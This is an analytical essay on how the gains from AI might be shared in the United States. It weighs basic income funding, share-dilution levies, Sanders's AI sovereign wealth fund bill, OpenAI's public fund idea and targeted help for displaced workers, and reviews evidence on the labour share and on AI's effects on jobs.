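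By his estimate, the levy would raise $1.76 trillion a year and pay every adult and child about $365 a month. These figures don't match, because $1.76 trillion divided among 340 million people is about $430 a month, and paying $365 would take only $1.5 trillion. The discrepancy matters little to the principle, and either amount is far more than Bridgewater's token tax would raise in a year if its $600 billion is a total through 2030.

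Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would become a smaller fraction of the company. Santens describes this as gentle, and says the very rich might earn 8.5% a year instead of 10%. Over 30 years, though, $100,000 would grow to about $1.16 million at the lower rate and $1.74 million at the higher one, so a long-term investor would end up with a third less. The richest tenth of households own most American stock, so they would bear most of that loss, and the bottom half would lose almost nothing.

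The plan addresses one worry about public ownership. The government would never hold a lasting stake in any company, so politicians couldn't use its votes to reward friends or punish enemies. But the buyers of the shares would mostly be people and institutions that already have money, so the faucet would give the public part of the income from capital and leave ownership nearly as concentrated as before. Altman and Bridgewater would consider that a serious defect. Santens would presumably answer that people on low incomes need the money more than the shares.

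The proposal also faces practical difficulties. Santens wants to sell considerably more stock than the roughly $1.1 trillion that American companies bought back in 2025, the figure he cites to argue that the market can absorb the sales. Many of the companies covered would be private, which would make their shares harder to sell. A company might also be able to escape dilution by moving its legal home abroad, even though its shareholders can't escape it by moving.

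A permanent fund could also pay for a basic income. Meade's social dividend was a version of this, and OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund could pay citizens a regular dividend. If a fund owned 30% of the same companies and paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute 1.5% of their total value, the same as the faucet. The choice between the fund and the faucet then depends on how much one trusts the government as a shareholder and whether the country can wait for the fund to grow.

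Trammell and Ho classify plans for sharing wealth after AI can do most human work. They compare only what people get, setting aside how governments raise the revenue. On that basis, the dispute with Bridgewater is mainly about whether citizens should hold the shares themselves.

### Cost, work and dependence

Critics usually begin with the total cost, which is very large for any substantial payment to 340 million people. Advocates reply that the total is misleading, since most people would pay some of the money and receive it back. In *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, Santens estimates that a 10% value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, could fund payments of over $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, to every citizen and green card holder. If shops passed the whole tax on to customers, a person would lose money only if they spent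 more than $54,000 a year on taxed goods, and a family of four only if they spent more than $216,000.

The reply shows that most people could come out ahead, but not that the payment would be enough. Nobody can live on $450 a month in an American city, so Santens combines several sources: the share levy, a small tax on every bank payment that he thinks could pay $485 a month, and a tax credit of $375. Together they come to just over $1,200 a month, slightly below the official poverty line for a person living alone. He would raise the taxes a bit further to clear that line. Someone who lost a $60,000 salary would be protected from destitution but would still be about $45,000 a year worse off. Musk speaks of a "high" income, but nobody has shown how to fund a payment that replaces a professional's salary.

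A basic income could strengthen the incentive to work for people on benefits and weaken it for higher earners. Many existing benefits discourage work. If a benefit of $1,000 a month falls by a dollar for each dollar earned, someone who takes a job paying $1,200 a month gains only $200. With a basic income of $1,000 a month and a 30% tax on wages, the same job adds $840. But a nurse who already earns $5,000 a month would get the $1,000 regardless, and would keep less of each extra hour's pay if taxes had gone up, so some nurses would probably work fewer shifts. Cash trials have mostly found small reductions in work, but no trial has paid everyone in a country for life.

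AI could make the objection that regular payments lead people to work less less important. If a nurse cuts back her hours, the country loses little once machines can do her job, but until then patients get less care. A generous payment would do the most damage if it began before machines could replace the lost work, which is a reason to start low and raise it as output grows.

Some people object that regular cash payments are unfair. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and aren't entitled to public funds. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that rich heirs already live without working and few people demand that they get a job. They add that a lot of useful work, such as looking after children or an ill parent, is unpaid. Their main reply is that the payment distributes an inheritance, which nobody has to earn.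 That seems right about the part of income that really is inherited. The argument is stronger when the money comes from shares or land than when it comes from taxes on other people's work.

The objection closest to Bridgewater's is that a government that pays everyone's living costs has power over everyone, because they depend on it. Widerquist answers in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) that people without property are already dependent, because they must work for someone who has it. An unconditional payment reduces that dependence, and officials can't stop it when a recipient misses an appointment. Weeks worries that plans designed by AI companies, such as credits for their computing power, would make people dependent on those companies. She wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

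These replies work well for a payment that supplements wages, but less well if most people have no other income. Workers today can strike, and governments need their taxes. If AI took away both kinds of influence, recipients could protect the payment only by voting. Shareholders would be somewhat safer, though they also rely on governments to enforce their property rights.

Money also can't replace everything people get from a job. Work gives them colleagues, a routine and the knowledge that someone needs what they do. Musk compares work in the future to growing tomatoes, which some people will do because they enjoy it, even though they could buy better ones at the store. That may suit people who like gardening, but nobody depends on a hobby gardener's tomatoes, and many people want to be needed more than that.

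Supporters of a basic income reply that the payment lets people do things that others value but won't pay for, such as coaching a team or caring for a neighbor. They also argue that a payment to everyone carries no stigma, whereas a benefit for people who have failed to find work does. Defenders of ownership can say that a shareholder has a standing that a recipient of government checks lacks. That may be true, but a person living on dividends from shares the government handed out has also lost the job, and neither plan restores the work if that is what people miss.

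## Other plans: a public fund that owns the shares, or targeted help for workers

The government could also keep the shares itself and spend the income on the public, as Meade suggested in the 1960s. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has put a version of this into a bill that would take half of every large AI company. Others think paying everyone, in shares or in cash, is wasteful and would rather help the workers who lose their jobs.

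### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business, which it defines broadly. The definition includes developing large models, owning big data centers, supplying the chips and servers inside them, and making robots that work partly on their own. In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expect the act to cover Dell, IBM, Tesla and Nvidia.

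Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would now own 5%.

The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes that already exists, including any shares with extra votes. A founder who controlled 60% of the votes would then have 30%, and the government would have 50%.

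Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Alphabet, for example, would have to turn its AI business into a separate company that it no longer owned.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate its seven members from lists by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The directors it appointed would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so hurt the company financially.

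Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), gives the amount as monthly, which makes it twelve times too large.

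Finding $350 billion in cash every year would be difficult. At the usual dividend yield of about 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. AI companies that need money for data centers may well pay less. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares, so the commission would have to borrow, sell some shares anyway, or vote for higher dividends, which would leave the companies with less to invest.

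Congress would also have to approve the spending. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend the 5%, and it lists health care, education and housing alongside direct payments, although Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the 5% as a dividend paid directly to Americans. Congress could send everyone $1,000 one year and build housing with the money the next.

Sanders's office adds that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill bans it from using the fund to rescue a failing company. A fall would still affect the public, because if the shares halved in value, the payout would drop to about $500 a person.

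### Why collect a tax in shares

Sanders took the share tax from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who had proposed it a year earlier. Their main argument in *Sharing the Algorithm* is that technology companies often lose money for years while they grow, so a tax on profits collects nothing from them until they dominate a market. A company worth $100 billion with no profits owes no corporate income tax, but a 10% tax paid in shares would immediately give the public a stake worth $10 billion, and the company wouldn't need any cash to pay it.

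The tax also affects foreign owners. The United States can't easily tax the wealth of a Saudi state fund that has invested in an American AI company, but when the company issues new shares, the Saudi fund's stake shrinks along with everyone else's.

Dynan and colleagues add that companies move profits abroad and exploit special tax rules to leave more for their shareholders. If the government is a shareholder, it gets part of whatever tax they save.

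Companies trying to avoid the tax would then argue that they don't meet the definition of an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that scholars don't agree on what AI is, and they suggest holding companies to what they tell investors and customers. A company that advertises its AI to shareholders would find it hard to deny to the tax authorities that it has any. Sanders's bill also borrows their idea of requiring reports from buyers, so businesses that spend more than $25 million on AI products would have to tell the government whom they bought from.

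Collecting taxes in something other than money is unusual but not new. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz recount in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Still, they expect shareholders to sue, arguing that the share tax takes private property without compensation. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay the owners a fair price for their shares, which would be $7 trillion at Sanders's valuation.

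In their original article, the professors also had a smaller stake in mind and wrote that they did not envision the government controlling the companies. They support the bill even though a 50% stake would let the government win any vote in which one other shareholder joined it.

### OpenAI's fund and the voluntary stake

OpenAI's April policy paper proposes a milder version, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, so it would also own part of the businesses that use AI.

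The most important feature of the fund is where its money would come from, and OpenAI's proposal gives little detail about this. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the mechanisms vague, and OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". If general taxes paid for the fund, OpenAI's shareholders would give up very little, whereas under Sanders's bill they would lose half their stake.

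After Sanders announced his plan, President Trump and Altman began discussing a voluntary arrangement. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) says OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, or $147 per American. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each person about $7.

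Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a voluntary deal would be a form of corruption, in which companies give the president shares and get lighter regulation in return. They expect the shares to come without voting rights, and they warn that this administration or the next could cancel the deal. The charge of corruption is speculative, but a company that gives away shares worth $50 billion presumably expects something back.

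### Taken or bought, pooled or handed out

Sanders and Bridgewater both want the public to own AI companies, but their plans differ a lot in who pays. Bridgewater would buy shares with money from a tax on AI use. If the tax raised $150 billion a year, buying $7 trillion of stock at today's prices would take about 47 years. Even at $600 billion a year, it would take almost 12. Sanders's plan would reach that level of ownership within months of the law passing.

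Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the share tax, and some of them aren't rich. Suppose a family of four has $100,000 in a retirement fund, with a fifth of it in AI businesses that the bill covers. The family would lose half of that fifth, or $10,000. If Congress paid each person $1,000 a year, the payments would make up the loss in two and a half years. An investor with $10 million in the same fund would lose $1 million and receive the same $1,000 a year. The tax would therefore be strongly progressive, and most families would probably gain more than they lost, provided the payments were made.

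Bridgewater would give the shares to individuals, while Sanders would keep them in one fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered both and thought that handing out shares would compensate people more directly and visibly, but that small shareholders would be too passive to influence the companies. A common fund also includes newborns automatically, and nobody can sell their part of it when they are short of money and be left with nothing. But Congress would control the payouts, which is what Jensen of Bridgewater dislikes about a basic income.

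Sanders is much clearer than Bridgewater about voting. His office says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, and that the public must be able to slow AI down. Unlike giving each citizen a handful of shares, this is a serious answer for people whose main worry is that a few executives control AI. Critics dislike this voting power more than anything else in the bill.

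### An owner that also writes the rules

American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, worries that the government's directors would pursue political aims even when doing so hurt customers and other shareholders. Directors normally have a legal duty to the company and its owners, and the bill would release the government's appointees from much of it. Other directors might go along with them for fear of retaliation. Suppliers might put more care into their political connections than into their products.

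The government would also profit from the companies it regulates. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payout would shrink by about $100 a person. Voters used to the payment might oppose a worthwhile rule. American Action Forum expects companies to exploit the government's financial interest by getting its directors to support barriers against new competitors.

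The commission would also own half of every major rival. The bill forbids it to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same instructions. That doubt seems reasonable, because directors who believe that slower releases are safer would vote for them at every company, which would look a lot like coordination.

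Supporters reply that the commission's design would keep politics out. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it to the Federal Reserve. The commission's members couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, the president could remove them only for neglecting or abusing the job, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But if one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders would draw up every list of candidates, and the party could fill four of the seven seats.

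The professors also point out that American public pension funds have $5.3 trillion in assets and vote their shares without any obvious threat to capitalism. This is a good answer to people who object to any public ownership. It works less well for a 50% stake, because other shareholders can easily outvote a pension fund that owns 1% of a company.

Their best reply may be that the government is already becoming a shareholder. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. People who fear political interference might prefer a commission with published votes to deals that a president negotiates one company at a time, though people who want the government to own no shares will reject both.

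### What the tax would do to investment

The bill uses gross receipts only to determine which companies owe the tax. Those companies pay it in shares, so no cash would leave them. R Street misreads the bill as a tax on gross receipts, arguing that because the leading AI developers have no profits to share, the tax would take money they need to reinvest.

A share tax might do little harm to later investment if investors believed it would never recur, since it would fall on value that already exists. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also think enthusiasm for AI is strong enough to survive the tax. But Sanders's tax is "one-time" only for the shares that exist when it starts. Whenever a company later issued shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free.

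Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the government, sells $10 billion of new shares to build data centers. The company is now worth $110 billion. The government still owns half, so its stake has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. Private investors put in $10 billion, but their shares have risen in value by only $5 billion. Private investors would break even only if the data centers were worth twice what they cost.

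That is a heavy tax on raising money, and AI companies raise a lot of it. They could borrow or use their profits instead, but young companies often can't do much of either. Shares given to employees would also count as new shares. Congress could fix most of this by deleting the tax on later issues and accepting that the public's stake would shrink over time, as any other shareholder's does.

Startups would be exempt until they passed $200 million in annual AI sales. But their investors would know that success meant losing half the company, so they would pay less for shares from the beginning. R Street adds that the forced separations would stop large technology companies from funding AI with profits from their other businesses.

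Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still count as American if its managers stayed in the United States or its owners remained mostly the same. However, the bill couldn't stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress, although the broader idea of sharing AI profits has support in both parties. BillTrack50 (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders will then have to introduce it again.

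### The case against paying everyone

A public fund, citizen shares and a basic income all spread money across the whole population. If AI pushed 10 million people out of work, the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for could give each of them $35,000, or give every American about $1,030. The smaller payment would be welcome to someone with a job, but it would replace less than 2% of a lost $60,000 salary.

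The strength of this argument depends on how many people AI displaces and for how long. Both differ a lot between the four scenarios of Dynan and colleagues. Each scenario adds the effects of AI to the official budget projections for the next 30 years, in which federal debt rises from 101% of annual output to 175%.

| Scenario | Extra output after 30 years | Workers displaced | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt, in points of annual output |
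|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 16% | None | The richest fifth | −49 |
| 3. Jobs are lost and new ones appear | 16% | 2% | The richest fifth | −49 |
| 4. Owners win and many jobs disappear for good | 35% | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49 |

The falls in debt overstate how much room there would be to fund new programs. In the first scenario, about 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions and budgets for defense and schools would fall behind wages. Politicians have rarely let that happen for long, and if they raised spending to keep up, most of the improvement would vanish.

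Dynan and colleagues consider more generous benefits for people on low incomes and better public services in their second scenario, add help for workers who lose their jobs in the third, and bring in a basic income and public ownership only in the fourth. They estimate that a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. If it replaced existing benefits, a larger share of the money would go to healthy adults without children, and many poor families would lose out.

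### Help for people who lose their jobs

In the third scenario, about 3 million people at any time are out of work or have stopped looking because of AI. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $90 billion, less than 2% of the cost of that basic income.

Unemployment insurance already exists and pays people regardless of why they lost their jobs. It typically pays half the old wage for 26 weeks, up to a limit. A worker who earned $60,000 would get at most $15,000 in total, which isn't much for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Paying for longer would help, but people tend to look less hard for work while benefits last. The system also excludes many people in informal or gig work.

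Wage insurance supports people after they find a new job. Until 2022 the United States offered it to some workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The program paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year. Studies cited by Dynan and colleagues found that eligible workers went back to work sooner and didn't earn noticeably less in the long run, so the payment does not seem to have kept them in bad jobs.

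Retraining programs that screen applicants and train them for jobs that local employers need to fill have raised earnings substantially, but many other programs have done little. The need for help could be serious. When American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many former operators had lower-paid jobs or no job a decade later.

The case for targeted help is much weaker in the fourth scenario. Training people for new jobs is pointless if there aren't enough jobs, and wage insurance pays nothing to someone who never finds a new job. The government could instead hire people directly. Two New Deal programs each employed about 3 million people in the 1930s, when the labor force was about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and the elderly would suit such a program today, because it needs people more than machines and many families can't afford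 it.

They suggest that the government might start small now, with a modern version of the trade program and modest public purchases of shares, and expand either if things get worse, rather than choose one scenario and plan for it. Waiting for clear evidence would let the government aim its help better, but by then the owners of AI could be powerful enough to block a tax or a public stake. This proposal is much closer to Bridgewater's than the usual arguments for targeted help are, although Bridgewater would start on a far larger scale. The case for starting small seems strong to the extent that building a new agency or a system of accounts takes years.

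### Are existing taxes enough?

Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low and broad taxes, doubt that AI requires new taxes or programs. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), they argue that governments should tax all businesses by the same simple rules. AI companies will pay corporate tax when they make profits, and their investors will owe tax on their gains when they sell shares. Data centers already pay property tax, and Loudoun County in Virginia has so many of them that it was able to lower the tax burden on residents in 2025.

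Bunn and Muresianu are also skeptical that AI will cause mass unemployment. American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, and a similar number of people left or lost jobs, so a few large layoffs are weak evidence about the whole labor market. If disruption comes, they would improve unemployment insurance. They oppose a special program for workers who lose their jobs to AI because few eligible workers used the one for jobs lost to trade. Workers had trouble using that program partly because it was hard to show that trade was the reason they lost their jobs.

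Their advice on unemployment insurance is sensible and fits what Dynan and colleagues say about it. The claim about taxes is weaker. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second, but the debt falls by the same 49 points. This is because all the new income goes to owners, who Dynan and colleagues assume would pay about 15% of it in tax, compared with 25.9% on the mixture of wages and profits in the second scenario. At the higher rate, debt in the fourth scenario would fall by 94 points.

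Owners pay so little partly because they owe tax on a gain only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on the gain up to that point. Existing taxes would therefore work well if AI raised wages and profits together, but badly if it moved income from wages to profits. In response, the government could raise existing taxes on capital without creating a tax on AI or a public fund, though this might discourage saving and investment.

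### Waiting for unemployment to rise

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, has a bill that would use revenue from a token tax to fund jobs if unemployment rises. That condition addresses the objection that nobody knows how much displacement is coming. If AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, the jobs program won't be needed. Like Sanders's bill, Casar's will lapse at the end of this Congress unless it becomes law first.

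Dynan and colleagues also discuss automatic triggers, and suggest that public purchases of shares could begin once capital's share of income passed a set level. Purchases would then probably start after share prices had already risen. But a trigger based on unemployment alone would miss most of the damage in their fourth scenario, where most of the displaced workers stop looking for work and so aren't counted in the official unemployment rate.

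Many Americans seem to share Casar's preference for jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans that Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, published in December 2025. Respondents imagined a future in which robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than humans and most people had no traditional job. About 67% thought this would be mostly bad, and 21% mostly good.

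Respondents also chose "the best way to make sure people have income" if AI and robots did almost all paid work. The most popular choice, at 39%, was "a guaranteed public service/job program paying wages to anyone who wants one". Another 31% chose "a universal monthly cash payment to every adult (UBI)", 6% wanted no general assistance, and 24% weren't sure. Younger people leaned further toward the jobs program.

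The survey didn't offer company shares or a public fund as an answer, so it doesn't measure support for Bridgewater's or Sanders's plan. It also describes a far more extreme future than any of the four scenarios, and people who would want a public job in that world might be content with better unemployment insurance in a milder one. Congress isn't yet choosing between these plans. In July, Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of lawmakers grappling with what AI would do to federal taxes and spending.

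## Is AI moving income from workers to owners?

Which of these plans would help most depends on how AI affects workers' incomes. If it permanently moves a growing share of national income to owners, people without capital will fall further behind every year, and giving them capital addresses the cause. If it puts several million people out of work for a year or two, they need an income until they find new jobs. The labour share is now at a record low in the United States, but it is much harder to tell how much of that is due to AI.

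### Tasks that machines take over and tasks that people invent

Economists often study automation by dividing work into tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, explains the best-known model, in which an employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

Suppose the toy economy has 100 tasks and customers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60%. If AI takes over 15 of the people's tasks, the labour share falls to 45%.

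Total wages fall by less than that, because cheaper production raises output, and some of the extra spending goes to the tasks people still do. When output rises from 100 to 120, wages come to 54. They would get back to 60 only if output reached 133. The effect on total wages therefore depends on how much better the machine is than the person it replaces. A self-checkout that is barely cheaper than a cashier still replaces the cashier, but it adds almost nothing to output, so there is little extra spending on other people's work.

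New tasks push the labour share back up. If AI leads to 20 new tasks that customers want a person to do, such as taking legal responsibility for the decisions of AI agents, people do 65 of 120 tasks, and the labour share recovers to 54%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor in the United States by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Labor's share of income can therefore fall for decades without AI.

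### How far the owners' share could rise

The toy economy assumed that customers always spend the same amount on each task, but in practice spending shifts when prices change. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms switch between machines and workers. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines, relative to workers, when machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages.

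Suppose machines become 10% cheaper. If firms then use only 5% more of them per worker, they spend less on machines, and the capital share in the toy economy falls from 40% to about 39%. If they use 20% more, the share rises to about 42%. At an elasticity of 1, the lower price and the greater use cancel out, so the share stays at 40%.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think AI will push the elasticity above that threshold. The title of their *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, refers to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

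Trammell and Patel say he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less and workers became more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy.

AI could change this if robots can do all the work, including building more robots. A shortage of workers would then never limit the use of extra capital, and the owners' share of income would approach 100%. But this requires AI to replace people in nearly all work. A household might spend $50 on machine-made goods and $50 on care from people. If the goods become 90% cheaper and the household buys twice as many, it spends $10 on them and has $90 left for care. People then receive 90% of the household's spending, up from 50%, even though machines produce twice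 as much. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could rise like this if some important work still needs a person.

If no such work remained, the distribution of wealth would determine the distribution of income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The highest recorded Gini coefficient for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but they wouldn't do much to spread the gains because AI doesn't make an ordinary house in Kansas City any more productive.

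The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but argues that this is very different from its reaching 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to accumulate forever. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting, and they also have to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year, the next machine has to earn at least 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks returns could well drop below that level eventually, leaving the capital share at 60% or 70%.

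His point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. If this year's chips lose value because next year's are cheaper, then adding computing power also becomes cheaper, which encourages investors to add more. The evidence from past elasticities is also weak, though this helps Trammell and Patel. The studies in their review end in 2017, when machines couldn't write a usable report or computer program.

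Whether capital's share of income ends up at 70% or 100% hardly matters for the choice between shares and cash. At 70%, people who own no capital would have no claim on most of the country's income, even if their wages held up.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital could hurt the people it is meant to help. If investors can easily build elsewhere or save less, a tax leaves the country with fewer machines and workers with lower wages. This applies as much to a basic income funded by a tax on capital as to public ownership of shares. The problem matters less once wages are a small part of people's income.

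### What the official figures show

The labour share for US businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau then reported 53.0% for the third quarter and also called this the lowest on record, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure upward, so a difference of a few tenths of a point doesn't mean much.

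The labour share has fallen much more over the long term. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Workers now get about $53 of every $100 of output, compared with $64 then. The fall of 11 points is approximate, because the 2000 figure comes from a 2017 article by the Bureau, which has since revised its data. Much of the fall came before 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

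A broader measure of workers' share covers the whole economy, including government. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If workers' share for the full year is also below half, 2026 will be the only such year since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

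Some of the other half isn't income that owners can spend. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, which is roughly the cost of replacing worn-out and outdated equipment and makes up about 17% of the total. Employees get about 60% of what remains. Rising depreciation can also lower workers' measured share when owners have gained nothing. If workers always receive 60% of income after depreciation, and depreciation rises from 16% to 18% of gross income, their share of gross income falls from 50.4% to 49.2%. AI makes this problem worse because chips go out of date much faster than buildings.

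Self-employed people's income is hard to divide between labor and capital. A plumber with her own van earns money from both her work and her equipment. The gross domestic income figure counts only employees' pay as labor income, so it excludes all her earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as an employee. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that this method accounted for about a third of the fall in the Bureau's measure of labor's share of income over the previous 25 years.

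Housing matters less here than in many debates about inequality, because the Bureau's series leaves out homes that people own and live in. Those homes therefore can't explain the series' decline. They do affect broader measures. The economist Matthew Rognlie showed that most of the rise in the capital share was in housing, as City Journal notes in an article on Piketty. Much of that income is rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which has nothing to do with automation. The fall in the Bureau's series since 2000 is probably real, though somewhat smaller than 11 points.

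### Is AI the cause?

Inflation explains some of the latest drop. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% in the second quarter but fell at a rate of 3.3% after inflation. Consumer prices must therefore have risen at a rate of about 6%, and wages usually take time to catch up with such a jump. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 17.8% higher than a year earlier.

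Pay has recovered a little since then, but the labour share hasn't. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Times of Oman. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, about the same as the average since 1947. If AI were already moving income to owners by making companies much more productive, output per hour should be growing faster.

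Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers' Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) blames decades of declining worker power and calls for a stronger labor movement. This explanation fits the timing better than AI does, since workers' share of income was falling long before companies had AI that could do office work. Both could be contributing now, because workers who can't bargain for higher pay will also get less of what AI produces.

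### Jobs and pay so far

AI isn't causing mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The monthly payroll estimate can easily be off by 100,000, so employment may have grown slightly. But hiring has stalled, which hurts people looking for their first job.

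Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people employers laid off or discharged in September. The count could be too high, because investors like to hear that a company is cutting costs with AI, or too low, because a company that stops hiring doesn't announce a layoff.

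The best evidence of harm to jobs concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations that AI could affect a lot, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones at the same employers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the others since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay barely changed.

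Comparing workers at the same company rules out the possibility that AI-exposed companies were just doing badly, but it leaves other possible explanations, such as a correction after technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson is now working with ADP's Nela Richardson on a live dashboard that tracks entry-level work, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*.

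*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had changed Danish workers' earnings and hours by no more than 1% on average. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their chatbot use and matched their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The study is careful, but it covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and AI has improved a lot since. It also provides little evidence about people who never got hired, so the Danish and American findings could both be right.

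More recent evidence from companies also shows small effects. In June, Bridgewater cited Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 20% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, Reuters reported. More than 90% of the firms using it said it hadn't affected their employment over six months, and among the rest, more had added staff than cut them. These figures count firms, not workers, so a small bakery may count as much as a large bank. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, also saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market in July, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

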